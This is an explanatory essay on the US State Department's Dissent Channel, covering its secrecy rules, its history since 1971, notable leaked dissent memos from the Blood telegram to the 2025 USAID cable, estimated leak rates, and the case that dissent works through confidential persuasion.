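# Leaked Government Dissent Memos and the Threat of Publicity

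## The Dissent Channel and its rule of secrecy

The Dissent Channel lets employees of the US State Department object in writing to American foreign policy. Their objections go to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. The department must reply to the author, forbids anyone to punish the author for writing, and requires everyone involved to keep the exchange secret. Some messages have still reached newspapers. They raise the question of whether leaders in any large organisation who respond to a secret objection are persuaded by its argument or afraid that it will be published.

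One view is that secrecy lets officials argue candidly and leaders change their minds without losing face. Another is that leaders pay attention because they know a message they ignore may leak. Sceptics doubt that the channel has much influence and think it mainly keeps disagreement internal. The question now also applies to AI companies, where staff may raise safety concerns through confidential internal routes.

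The channel's rules are in chapter 070 of volume 2 of the Foreign Affairs Manual, the State Department's rulebook. The department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets them out in ten pages, and later documents repeat the main provisions.

### Who may dissent, and about what

Any US citizen on the staff of the State Department or the Agency for International Development (USAID) may use the channel, but contractors and retired employees may not. The citizenship rule excludes a large group, because most of the State Department's locally employed staff are citizens of the countries where they work. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), a briefing for members of Congress, put the department's workforce at 50,400 locally employed staff, 13,800 Foreign Service employees and 11,200 civil servants.

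The message must concern foreign policy. An officer who suspects fraud or lawbreaking should go to the Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. The channel takes complaints about management or personnel only if they bear significantly on policy. These limits used to be looser. In 1974 an officer at the embassy in Honduras used the channel to complain of "blatantly illegal" requests from Congress, including one to smuggle gemstones in a diplomatic pouch, according to History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed*. In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, a diplomat who once oversaw the channel, link the narrowing to the creation of the inspector general's office in 1986 and to the whistleblower laws.

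The law protects policy dissenters less than it protects whistleblowers. The laws listed in the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) allow employees to tell Congress or an inspector general about lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. An officer who thinks a lawful policy is unwise has to rely on the promises in the manual.

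Declassified messages give an idea of what dissenters usually wrote. In June 1978 a political counsellor argued that Mobutu Sese Seko's regime in Zaire was beyond reform, and that Washington should either work with Belgium and France to remove him or reduce its presence there. A June 1982 message urged the department to withhold recognition and aid from General Ríos Montt in Guatemala until he set an election date and promised to step down.

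### The path of a message

Embassies and the State Department communicate by cable, a formal written message once sent by telegraph and now sent over secure computer networks. An ordinary embassy assessment carries the ambassador's name and can therefore express only one view, as an official of the Policy Planning Staff told the journalist Bird (1984) in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. Papers written in Washington go through clearance, in which each office with a stake approves the text or objects to it. If the offices cannot agree, the department requires the drafting office to send the proposal to a common superior along with the objector's memorandum. This procedure helps an office that disagrees with another office but does little for an officer who disagrees with her own chief.

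A dissent message needs no clearance. A political officer at an embassy who thinks US policy towards the host country is mistaken should first try the ordinary routes. She may use the Dissent Channel only if they cannot convey her view fully and in time. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's policy office, runs the channel, and she can ask it whether her case qualifies. The staff must keep that conversation confidential, and it may reject a message that fails the criteria. The department encourages her to show the draft to her supervisor but does not require it. The ambassador or a deputy must then promptly authorise transmission, which does not imply agreement with the contents.

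The dissenter's subject line must begin with the words "Dissent Channel". Otherwise the message may go to the wrong readers and lose its confidentiality. The channel is confidential but not anonymous. The message must open with a prescribed sentence that gives her name and post, so the people whose policy she criticizes learn who she is.

In Washington, the Policy Planning Staff must immediately send copies to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs (the department's third-ranking official), the Executive Secretary, and the chair of the Secretary's Open Forum. If the author works for another agency, the head of that agency also gets a copy. The staff's director may add other senior officials, taking the author's wishes into account. The 1978 message on Zaire, for instance, named three offices that its drafter wanted to reach.

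The director then has two working days to acknowledge receipt and normally 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. The procedure does not require anyone to change or even reconsider a policy.

The chair of the Open Forum monitors the channel and must clear every reply. Secretary Dean Rusk formalised the Open Forum in 1967 as a volunteer association of younger officers who would bring new ideas into policy debates. It was not very separate from the office it monitored. In 1984, as Bird reported, it operated out of the policy planning office itself. Its chair, John Reinertson, thought one reply to a message from Poland was inadequate and wrote directly to the Secretary, bypassing the planning director. The director's assistant complained that Reinertson regarded his job as "adversarial".

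Secretaries have varied in how much attention they gave the messages. A group within the Open Forum charged in 1984 that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw them. Antony Blinken said as Secretary in October 2021 that he was reading and answering every one.

### Secrecy, classification and leaks

The department forbids supervisors from discouraging or penalising use of the channel. An evaluation report may not include negative comments about an employee's use of it or the opinions expressed in a message, and an employee who finds such a comment can file a grievance. Complaints of reprisal go to the Inspector General, who can investigate and recommend action.

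The penalties for reprisal also apply to disclosure. Anyone who reveals the author or contents of a message to unauthorised people risks a letter of reprimand, suspension or dismissal, and in rare cases criminal penalties.

Secrecy is partly meant to shield the author. But the State Department also calls the messages "a most sensitive element in the internal deliberative process", which is a reason to protect them whatever the author wants. The rules have no provision for an author to waive secrecy and publish. An officer who warned the Secretary that she would release her message unless he acted on it would be threatening to break the rules that protect her. If the prospect of publicity gives dissent messages any force, it probably does so without an explicit threat.

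The channel's secrecy rule is separate from classification. The US government classifies information whose release could damage national security, and disclosing it can be a crime. The Congressional Research Service notes that the drafter of a dissent message classifies it "as appropriate" under the executive order on such secrets. Some messages may therefore be unclassified, but the rule still bars sharing them outside the channel. The department has long distinguished between classified material and other protected material. A document in the National Security Archive's collection explains that the marking "Limited Official Use" covers material that officials cannot classify but that other laws protect, such as personnel records. Eric Rubin, then president of the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, advised in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) that dissents should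 as a general rule be classified. Criminal law would then protect their secrecy, which otherwise rests mainly on the manual.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to the press or public of a document, its contents or its existence. Authorised releases also happen, but slowly. The department declassified many early messages in 2018 in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, and by 2023 all of these were at least 35 years old.

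### The rules since 1998

The 1998 provisions remained largely in place. The Congressional Research Service described the same deadlines and much the same recipients in 2017, and The Foreign Service Journal (2022) still quoted the opening policy statement in its 1998 wording. The Open Forum seems to have faded in the meantime, since the director of policy planning spoke of "reviving" it in another issue of The Foreign Service Journal (2022).

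The position since 2025 is less clear. On 8 April 2025 the department removed the descriptions of the Open Forum and the Policy Planning Staff from its manual. The State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025) replaces each with a notice that the section is "currently under review". The same notice replaced nearly every other entry in that chapter, including the one for the Secretary's own chief of staff, so it isn't evidence that anyone singled out or abolished the Open Forum. But the chapter no longer describes the job of the channel's monitor.

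The channel still exists. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), last revised in April, states that embassy staff may submit a dissenting statement, "including use of the Dissent Channel", without fear of penalty, and refers them to chapter 070. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that the union has honoured ten officers who used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID.

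Under rules revised in September 2026, a State Department employee who wants to publish an article on current foreign policy, even as a private person, must submit it to the department's public affairs bureau. The bureau has 15 working days to review the article and can in rare cases prohibit its publication. Views sent through the internal dissent channel are exempt from that review. The department tells job applicants that employees must publicly defend government policy despite personal reservations, that they may dissent internally, and that those who cannot defend the policy may consider resigning.

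It is unclear whether the ban on reprisal still protects dissenters as well as it once did. The department has added a "fidelity" category to employee evaluations, and 77 percent of respondents to a union survey in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) called it a major or moderate concern. As the union describes it, the category does not mention the channel by name, but the 1998 rules were strictest about keeping dissent from counting against anyone in evaluations.

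### A leaked letter and a new channel

The Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War and a management reform that began before the leak usually associated with the channel. In January 1970 William Macomber, the under secretary for administration, set thirteen task forces to work on modernising the department. Their 610-page report of November 1970 made more than 500 recommendations, including that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement.

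In the spring of that year, President Richard Nixon sent troops into Cambodia, and a group of Foreign Service officers signed a protest letter to Secretary of State William Rogers. Somebody leaked it to the press while they were still collecting signatures. Nixon telephoned Under Secretary U. Alexis Johnson in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers immediately. Johnson put him off and the signers kept their jobs, though Berndt and Holzer describe intense pressure to silence them.

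Accounts of the letter differ on its date and number of signers. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives 20 signers and dates the letter to Nixon's announcement of the invasion in April 1970. Bird writes that 50 junior officers wrote it on the eve of the decision. Berndt and Holzer count more than 50 signers and date it to November. The spring date fits the invasion far better, and November may be a confusion with the task forces' report. Because the letter leaked while it was still circulating, 20 and 50 could both be correct counts from different days, but none of the three sources explains its figure.

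Officers had the right to dissent before they had a procedure for it. A bulletin of 23 February 1971 said they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty", but not to whom or what would happen next. Staff at the consulate in Dhaka used this right in April, when they sent the protest now known as the Blood telegram. On 4 November 1971 the department cabled its first instructions, which asked that all dissent remain, "at least in the first instance, in-house". The chair of the Open Forum objected that nobody had to act on a dissent, and the Forum asked for an office to distribute and answer the messages. The department formally created the channel on 8 April 1972 and gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff. Because of this sequence, some histories date the channel to 1971 and others to 1972.

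The 1971 instruction was milder than the later rule. Read literally, its phrase "in the first instance" allowed an objection to go elsewhere if the department ignored it, which the 1998 text does not allow.

The timing suggests that the Cambodia leak contributed to the demand for secrecy. On 21 November 1971, less than three weeks after the instruction, the New York Times ran a story suggesting that the purpose of the channel was to curb leaks. The administration told reporters instead that the channel would give rank-and-file diplomats more influence, which The Foreign Service Journal calls a distortion, and later critics have read the channel as a means of containing dissent. The reform effort shows that there was also a real demand for open argument, since the recommendation came from a task force on "the Stimulation of Creativity". Most likely the right to dissent came from the reformers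 and the secrecy condition came partly from the fear of leaks, although the published history includes no document in which an official says so.

### How many messages

Because the department keeps the messages secret, outsiders have had to estimate how many there are. The estimates agree rather well once each is matched to its period. Bird arrived at 123 for the years from 1971 to November 1984, or about nine a year. Wikipedia's article on the channel spreads the same 123 over four decades, which would mean about three a year and is far too low. Berndt and Holzer, who had access to the files, counted 404 messages in the department's retired holdings in 2023. They put the average at almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, which matches 404 messages over those 46 years, so their total appears to stop at 2017. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) estimated about ten a year.

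| Source | Period | Messages | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | about 9 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1971 to 1995 | more than 200 | at least 8 |
| Berndt and Holzer | 1972 to 2017 | 404 | almost 9 |
| The Foreign Service Journal | founding to 2017 | "hundreds" | about 10 |

The two accounts also differ slightly in their yearly counts. Bird found no messages in 1971 and four in 1972, while Berndt and Holzer give five for the two years together; the Blood telegram may be the fifth. Both put the record in 1977, Jimmy Carter's first year as president, but Bird counts 28 messages and Berndt and Holzer 33. Berndt and Holzer's later figure deserves more trust because it comes from the files, whereas Bird relied heavily on interviews. A single labour officer in Australia sent as many as a dozen messages that year, so a disagreement over which of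 his cables to count could explain the whole gap.

Use of the channel varies widely from year to year. Officers sent only five messages in 1983 and three in the first ten months or so of 1984. Among the people Bird interviewed about the decline, the head of the Foreign Service's personnel system thought the ordinary routes might be working better, but many officers said they were afraid. Dissent messages are rare even at the average rate of about nine a year from the State Department and USAID combined. The State Department alone had about 25,000 Foreign Service and civil service employees in 2017.

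## Dissent messages that reached the press

By 2017, the press had obtained only a handful of the roughly 400 dissent messages on file. Most of the known leaks are recent and concern bitterly disputed decisions, such as the refusal to bomb Syrian government forces in 2016, the travel ban of 2017 and the closure of USAID in 2025.

The timing of a leak affects what a case can show about publicity. If a newspaper prints a draft before the dissenters file it, leaders cannot answer it privately first. If the leak follows the official reply, leaders have already answered without public pressure, so a later change of policy is easier to link to the publicity. Whether the dissenters used the dissent channel also matters, because some famous "dissent cables" were letters or ordinary cables.

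### The Blood telegram, 1971

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where a party that wanted autonomy had just won nearly every seat. Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, sent cables urging Washington to condemn the killings, but it did not. On 6 April, twenty Americans who worked in the city for the consulate, the aid agency and the US information service sent a joint telegram of protest.

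The signers wrote that their government had "failed to denounce atrocities" and that many people would see "moral bankruptcy" in its conduct. They wanted Washington to redirect its policy but left their detailed proposals for a second telegram, which they sent on 10 April. Blood added that he expected the Bengalis to win and thought it foolish to lose their goodwill by backing "the likely loser".

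Accounts differ on how many people signed the telegram. The official text, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*, lists 20 names. Blood did not sign because he thought it improper to do so while he was in charge of the post. Nine specialists on South Asia in Washington wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers on the same day to support the telegram. Histories that count 29 signers probably combine the two groups. A similar mix-up may explain why *The Foreign Service Journal* (2017) names Howard Schaffer, later ambassador to Bangladesh, as a signer although he is not on the list.

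The telegram reached Washington at about five in the morning. At 9:35 Rogers discussed it by telephone with Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. The State Department published the transcript in *South Asia Crisis, 1971*, a volume of official documents. Rogers complained that the staff in Dhaka had "given it lots of distribution so it will probably leak". Kissinger predicted that it would get to Senator Ted Kennedy, who had called him before about leaked cables. Rogers said the department was trying to get back as many copies as it could.

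The two men then planned for a possible news story. Kissinger intended to keep the telegram from Nixon until after the president's speech on Southeast Asia the next day, "unless it hits the wires". Rogers wanted the department to release its answers when the stories came out. They discussed the killings in only a few lines, mostly exchanging reasons to doubt the reports. The prospect of a leak got their attention within hours, but it didn't make them more receptive to the argument.

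Kissinger came to believe that the signers had written the telegram to be leaked. In his memoirs he suggested that the consulate had chosen a low classification so that many people in Washington would see it. The consulate did use the lowest of the three levels, "Confidential", and officials in Washington added a limit on distribution only after the telegram arrived. But a low classification was also a natural choice, because the text contained opinions and hardly any secret information. Blood explained that he had allowed a telegram because the matter was urgent and the consulate had no other means of communication.

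The department replied the next day. Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, drafted the reply and Rogers approved it. Sisco wrote that reports of atrocities conflicted and that the department had not been silent. He cited several public statements, none of which addressed the atrocities that the Dhaka consulate had reported.

Nixon ordered Blood's transfer because of the telegram, and the administration continued to support Pakistan. Kissinger later explained that Pakistan was the administration's only channel to China, which it was then secretly courting, and conceded "some merit to the charge of moral insensitivity". Bangladesh became independent in December, as Blood had expected. The diplomats' union gave Blood an award for constructive dissent that year. Blood recalled that Rogers, who presided at the ceremony, seemed "a little embarrassed".

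It is unclear whether any newspaper obtained the telegram during the crisis. It is therefore better evidence of how leaders behave when they expect a leak than of the effects of a leak. The telegram also predates the Dissent Channel, although many histories call it the first message sent through it.

### Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan

Few dissents seem to have reached the press over the next four decades. The Cambodia letter had leaked in 1970, and a protest over Bosnia leaked in the early 1990s. The historian Hannah Gurman therefore dates the start of leaking too late in The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, which describes it as a growing trend that began with John Brady Kiesling, a diplomat who resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

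The record on Bosnia is confused. In April 1993 twelve State Department specialists on the Balkans wrote to Secretary Warren Christopher to urge military action against Bosnian Serb forces, and the New York Times soon reported their letter. The Congressional Research Service instead refers to a leaked Dissent Channel message of 1992. *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria* (Landler, 2016) mentions a 30-page dissent whose authors met Christopher, who took office only in January 1993. These may be separate documents or muddled descriptions of one protest, and it is uncertain whether the twelve specialists used the Dissent Channel.

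In May 1993 the Clinton administration proposed arming Bosnia's government and bombing Serb forces, but its European allies refused. NATO began a sustained bombing campaign in August 1995, and the Dayton peace agreement followed that autumn. The Congressional Research Service notes that people have credited the leaked message as an impetus for Dayton, and it is the only leaked message that the briefing describes as likely to have affected policy. However, the war continued for more than two years after the protest before the bombing began.

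Kiesling is also an awkward case because he became well known for his resignation letter, which newspapers printed in February 2003, the month before the invasion of Iraq. He was one of four diplomats who sent dissent messages on Iraq in 2003 and 2004, three of whom resigned. A resignation letter is not a confidential objection in the same sense, since an author who is leaving has less reason to fear reprisal.

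Karl Eikenberry, the US ambassador in Kabul, also dissented outside the Dissent Channel. In November 2009 he sent Secretary Hillary Clinton two ordinary classified cables arguing against a large troop increase because he doubted that President Hamid Karzai was a reliable partner. The press reported the gist within days, while President Barack Obama was still deciding. On 1 December Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops. The New York Times published the full cables in January 2010, too late to affect the decision.

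As an ambassador, Eikenberry could reach the Secretary directly and did not need a special channel to be heard, but his cables still leaked.

### The Syria memo, 2016

In June 2016, 51 State Department officials signed a dissent message calling for American air strikes on the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. His government was repeatedly breaking a partial ceasefire, and the signers thought he would not negotiate seriously unless he faced a military threat. They proposed "a judicious use of stand-off and air weapons", mainly aircraft and missiles that can strike from a distance. They thought Secretary of State John Kerry could then lead a diplomatic effort like the one that had produced the nuclear agreement with Iran.

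The signers admitted that strikes would increase tension with Russia, whose aircraft were bombing on Assad's side, but said they did not want to slide into war with it. They did not propose sending ground troops. Landler pointed out that the draft did not address what would happen if Assad fell, a question American military commanders had raised when resisting intervention.

A State Department official gave the New York Times a draft of the dissent message. The newspaper reported it on 16 June, when senior officials had only just received the message and no one had replied. The Wall Street Journal had also seen copies.

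Klapper (2016) reports in *50 U.S. diplomats dissent of Obama's Syria policy in internal memo*, an Associated Press article, that officials said the diplomats had sent the document in a confidential form and the department had since classified it. The New York Times posted a draft online, but the department still declined to release the message or discuss its contents.

The number of signatures attracted more notice than the argument, which was familiar. Most of the signers were mid-level officials who had worked on Syria, among them a desk officer and a former deputy to the ambassador in Damascus. *Dozens of U.S. diplomats urge military strikes against Syria's Assad* (Walcott and Mohammed, 2016) quotes Robert Ford, who had resigned in 2014 out of frustration with the policy, calling 51 "an astonishingly high number." But he added that working-level staff had been pressing for a tougher line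 for four years. The White House had already rejected a similar argument in 2012, when Obama turned down Clinton's plan to arm and train Syrian rebels.

Kerry responded warmly. On 17 June he called the message "an important statement" but said he had not yet seen it. Four days later he met about ten of the signers for half an hour (Mohammed, 2016, *Kerry meets authors of dissenting cable on U.S. Syria policy*). DW's *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria* (2016) cited reports that he had called the memo "very good".

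*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a study of federal dissent procedures by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the signers' personal meeting with the Secretary as an apparent exception to the norm. The publicity may have helped them get it, but Kerry also had his own reason to welcome them. He had argued within the administration for stronger action and complained privately that White House resistance weakened his negotiating position with Russia, so the leak embarrassed the president more than it embarrassed him.

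The message did not change Obama's policy. Officials told reporters in the first week that they expected no change, and he left office in January 2017 without attacking Assad's forces. The Congressional Research Service briefing that found no shift in policy is dated 7 April 2017. On the same day, President Donald Trump had missiles fired at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. His strike was meant to punish the use of chemical weapons, whereas the signers had wanted force to uphold a ceasefire and compel negotiations.

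### The travel ban memo, 2017

On 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump signed an executive order that barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days and suspended the admission of refugees for 120. Diplomats began circulating drafts of a dissent message that weekend. They argued that the order would keep out more than 200 million legitimate travellers to stop a very small number of dangerous ones, and would not make the country safer. They also called it contrary to the constitutional values that federal employees swear to uphold.

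The draft became public before its authors had finished it. The Atlantic obtained a copy, and the legal website Lawfare published the text first, according to Defense One (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that on Monday 30 January the organisers were still collecting edits and signatures, and several versions were circulating. The five-page draft was marked "sensitive but unclassified", so sharing it broke the channel's confidentiality but not the rules on classified information.

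That afternoon a reporter asked Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, about the memo. "They should either get with the program or they can go," he said. He added that anyone who had a problem with Trump's agenda should consider whether to stay in the post. The State Department's spokesman, Mark Toner, was much milder, saying that the department and its acting secretary valued and respected the process, which let employees speak "candidly and privately to senior leadership". The message was already public when he said this, and it had not been officially filed.

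The organisers submitted it on Tuesday to Tom Shannon, the acting secretary. The reported number of signers rose over those days:

- On Monday, US officials told the Associated Press that at least several hundred diplomats had said they would sign.
- On Tuesday, a State Department official put the number of people willing to sign at more than 800, in Khaosod English's *Diplomats Defy White House Warning, Criticize Travel Ban* (2017), which carried an Associated Press report.
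- Toh (2017), in *900 State Department Officials Are Reportedly Protesting Against Trump's Travel Ban*, gave about 900 later that day.
- Gurman wrote of about 1,000, and The Washington Diplomat's *Trump's Refugee Ban Sparks Uproar at State Department* of more than 1,000.

These numbers are consistent with a list that was still growing. Many people were willing to sign after Spicer's public threat, but it is unclear whether the threat or the publicity led them to sign, because the organisers were recruiting across the whole department at the same time. Some officials would speak to reporters only anonymously, in part because they feared retaliation.

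The government did not withdraw the ban in response to the memo. A federal judge blocked it on 3 February, and Trump replaced it in March with a revised order that left out Iraq. The Supreme Court upheld a third version in June 2018, and President Joe Biden revoked it on his first day in office in January 2021. The 2017 changes followed lawsuits and street protests as well as the memo, but the lawsuits explain them most directly because the court order forced the administration to act.

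This case provides little evidence about how leaders respond to confidential dissent, because they never received this objection in confidence. The White House publicly rejected it a day before it reached the acting secretary.

### The child soldiers memo, 2017

The Child Soldiers Prevention Act requires the Secretary of State to list each year the governments whose forces, or armed groups they support, recruit or use child soldiers. A listed government cannot receive certain kinds of American military aid and arms licences unless the president waives the ban in the national interest.

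In June 2017 Secretary Rex Tillerson left Myanmar, Iraq and Afghanistan off the list, against the advice of specialists in his department. About a dozen officials objected in a dissent message in late July. Their main complaint was that Tillerson had broken the Act, since the department had evidence that all three governments used child soldiers. They also wrote that the omission would damage the department's credibility and signal to other governments "that minimal efforts are enough".

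Brian Hook, the director of policy planning, replied at the start of September, within the channel's deadline, and rejected the signers' objection. He accepted that the three countries used child soldiers but distinguished governments making sincere, if incomplete, efforts to stop from those doing little or nothing.

Reuters obtained the memo and reported it on 21 November, nearly three months after Hook's reply. Among the major leaks, this is the clearest example of a memo leaking after the official answer. However, Reuters had already publicized the subject in June, when it reported that Tillerson was overruling his staff.

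The next list, in June 2018, included Myanmar and Iraq. The department added Afghanistan in 2019, so within two years it had listed all three countries that the dissenters named. Confidential argument alone had failed in 2017, so this case supports the use of publicity more than the Syria or travel ban memos do.

Several other things had changed by then. Trump had dismissed Tillerson in March 2018 and replaced him with Mike Pompeo. Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out of the country from August 2017, which made leniency towards Myanmar harder to defend. The law also required a new decision every year, so officials could correct the list without reversing the old decision. A listing did not necessarily cut off aid, because the president could grant a waiver.

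### Leaks from 2019 to 2025

In 2019 State Department lawyers used the channel to object to an agreement that treated Guatemala as a "safe third country" and let the United States send asylum seekers from other countries to make their claims there. The lawyers argued that this violated American asylum law, given how violent Guatemala was. The press learned of their objection, but the transfers began that November. The Biden administration suspended the agreement in February 2021, and the change of president is enough to explain the reversal.

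Two messages followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The signers protested against Trump's incitement of the violence and criticised Pompeo for failing to acknowledge Biden's victory clearly. They also wanted Pompeo to support consultations on removing Trump under the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and cabinet transfer a president's powers. The messages became public within days. According to the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021), the research group posted the text of one on 13 January. The cabinet did not invoke the amendment, and Trump's term ended a week later, so there was little policy left for the dissenters to change.

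The war in Gaza led to several dissent messages. In November 2023, 100 State Department and USAID employees signed a five-page memo accusing Biden of "spreading misinformation" about the war and Israel of "war crimes". The signers also accused White House staff of "a clear disregard for the lives of Palestinians", according to TheBlaze, a conservative news site. Axios obtained a copy of the memo and reported its contents in *Scoop* (2023). The junior diplomat who organised the memo had already suggested on social media that Biden was complicit in genocide.

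The State Department repeated its support for the Dissent Channel but did not publicly answer the criticisms. Politico had obtained a separate Gaza memo a week earlier, though it was unclear whether its authors had filed it. The United States continued to arm Israel and in December vetoed a United Nations resolution demanding a ceasefire.

In early March 2025 Reuters saw a message to Secretary Marco Rubio protesting against the dismantling of USAID. More than 700 people had signed it, according to a US official cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling* (2025). The signatories wrote that freezing aid without a meaningful review endangered American personnel abroad, damaged alliances and created openings for rivals. They added that promised waivers for life-saving programmes were not working because the money was still blocked. By then the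 administration had decided to end nearly 5,800 of 6,200 multi-year aid awards.

Andrea Capellán, one of the ten USAID dissenters honoured by the diplomats' union, said that Secretary Rubio had publicly denied that the cable existed. None of the earlier messages had met with this reaction. The Foreign Service Journal quotes her but not Rubio. The cable it describes is probably the one Reuters saw, since the arguments about national security, the danger to staff and the humanitarian damage match closely. If so, Rubio denied the existence of a document that Reuters had read and quoted.

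The Foreign Service Journal credits the message with prompting inquiries from Congress and closer scrutiny of the cuts. Eric Burkett, another of the ten, was proud to have signed "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". USAID stopped operating as a separate agency on 1 July 2025. There is no well-documented leak of a dissent message from 2026.

### The record in one table

The table includes objections from outside the channel because later writers often count them as dissent messages.

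| Date and subject | Signers | Dissent message? | Who obtained it | Timing of leak | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, invasion of Cambodia | 20 to more than 50 | No, predates channel | The press | Before delivery | Invasion went ahead; US troops left by the end of June |
| April 1971, East Pakistan | 20 | No, predates channel | No confirmed leak | Not applicable | Support for Pakistan continued |
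| 1992–93, Bosnia | 12 on the 1993 letter | Accounts conflict | New York Times (1993 letter) | After delivery | NATO bombing and peace agreement in 1995 |
| February 2003, Iraq (Kiesling) | 1 | Public text was a resignation letter | Several newspapers | On resignation | Invasion went ahead |
| November 2009, Afghanistan (Eikenberry) | 1 | No, ordinary cables | Press, then New York Times for full text | Gist before the decision, text after it | 30,000 more troops |
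| June 2016, Syria | 51 | Yes | New York Times, Wall Street Journal | After filing, before reply | No strikes under Obama |
| January 2017, travel ban | About 1,000 | Yes | The Atlantic, Lawfare | Before filing | Courts blocked the first order; a later version survived until 2021 |
| July 2017, child soldiers | About 12 | Yes | Reuters | After reply | Myanmar and Iraq listed in 2018, Afghanistan in 2019 |
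| 2019, Guatemala asylum agreement | Several lawyers | Yes | The press | Unclear | Transfers went ahead; suspended in 2021 |
| January 2021, Capitol attack (two messages) | Unclear | Yes | The press, National Security Archive | Within days | Cabinet did not invoke the 25th Amendment |
| July 2021, risk of collapse in Afghanistan | 23 | Yes | Wall Street Journal (contents) | After Kabul fell | Withdrawal ended on 30 August |
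| November 2023, Gaza | 100 | Yes | Axios | Reply unknown | Arms supplies to Israel continued |
| Early 2025, USAID | More than 700 | Yes | Reuters | After filing, reply unknown | USAID closed as a separate agency |

The Bosnia and child soldiers cases were the only ones in which policy later moved towards what the dissenters wanted without a court order or a new president, and both changes came after a long delay. Officials usually praised the channel in public even when they rejected the message. Spicer's threat and Rubio's reported denial, both from Trump administrations, were exceptions.

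### How often messages leak

Berndt and Holzer count 404 Dissent Channel messages up to 2017 in The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the best starting point for estimating a leak rate. Three definite Dissent Channel messages leaked in that period, on Syria, the travel ban and child soldiers. Including the Bosnia and Kiesling cases would make five, so the leak rate is about 0.7 to 1.2 percent.

The share of messages that leaked is much higher for recent years. The table contains nine definite dissent messages that leaked from 2016 to 2025, counting the two of January 2021 separately. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach estimate that the channel was used five to ten times a year on average, which would mean 50 to 100 messages over the decade, of which 9 to 18 percent leaked. Leaving out Guatemala and Kabul, where the press may have had only a description of the contents, lowers the range to 7 to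 14 percent.

Both estimates are rough, mainly because use of the channel varies so much from year to year that an average from earlier decades may be badly wrong for the years since 2017. If controversies such as Gaza produced dozens of messages that stayed secret, the true rate for those years is below 9 percent.

The number of leaks is also uncertain. A brief newspaper item from the 1970s about a minor dissent is easy to miss today, while leaks since 2016 have left many traces online, and this difference must explain part of the apparent rise. Reporters may also read a message without mentioning it, or describe "internal opposition" without revealing that it came through the channel. But writers sometimes call a document a "dissent cable" when it never went through the channel, which inflates the count.

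Missing records can't easily explain a rise this large, though. Matching even the low estimate of the recent leak rate, 7 percent, would require about 27 leaks among the roughly 385 messages sent before 2016, and only one or two are known. Email is a likely cause because it let dissenters gather signatures from embassies around the world in a few days. The Congressional Research Service notes that the size of the travel ban memo made it hard to keep confidential.

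A message with more signers could be much more likely to leak. If each person with a copy independently had a one in a thousand chance of giving it to a reporter, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n people, or about 1 percent for ten people, 5 percent for 51 and 63 percent for 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another and senior officials who receive a message can leak it too. But they fit the record, in which mass petitions leaked quickly while hundreds of messages from one or a few officers apparently stayed secret.

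## The case that dissent works by confidential argument

Most officials who have run the Dissent Channel or received its messages believe dissent works by persuading leaders in private. They think a leak does harm even if the dissenters are right, because the Secretary of State then has a political problem to manage and less reason to think about the argument.

### The insiders' account

Berndt and Holzer make the fullest case for this view. They answer "In short, yes" to the question of whether messages have an impact. They say messages have prompted the department to review policies, adapt them or change the timetable for carrying them out. Messages have also led bureaus, the department's regional and specialist divisions, to consult more widely and ask their own staff for alternative views. Berndt and Holzer acknowledge that some people think the channel has little influence, or see it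 as a way for senior officials to appear open-minded.

Outsiders would not notice much of this influence. Some dissenters ask for a whole new policy, but others object only to a particular action as too weak or too strong, or ask leaders to reconsider a decision before it takes effect. If leaders grant one of these narrower requests, the announced policy may look the same as before.

Berndt and Holzer also write that a dissent can fail at the time but shape how leaders think about the same problem years later. Holzer compares this to what the psychologist Todd Kashdan calls the "sleeper effect" of dissent, in which colleagues often reject a dissenter at first and come to appreciate the dissent later.

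They believe that secrecy makes authors more honest, and that a leak can turn a policy tool into a "political weapon" against either the dissenters or senior officials. Holzer advises dissenters to anticipate the counterargument, offer something achievable, win allies one at a time and show loyalty to the institution. Authors have much more reason to follow this advice when they are trying to persuade the Secretary than when they are writing for the newspapers.

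The retired diplomat Harry Kopp similarly argues in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* that the leaks of the Syria and travel ban memos shifted their audience from senior officials to the public, and that the memos then became political statements, "valued chiefly for their bulk". Earlier dissenters could not rely on numbers. Robert Ford, the former ambassador to Syria, said in Connecticut Public's *State Department Dissent On Syria Approach Signals Divide Within Administration* (2016) that in 28 years he had heard of dozens of dissent messages, but none with more than about six signatures.

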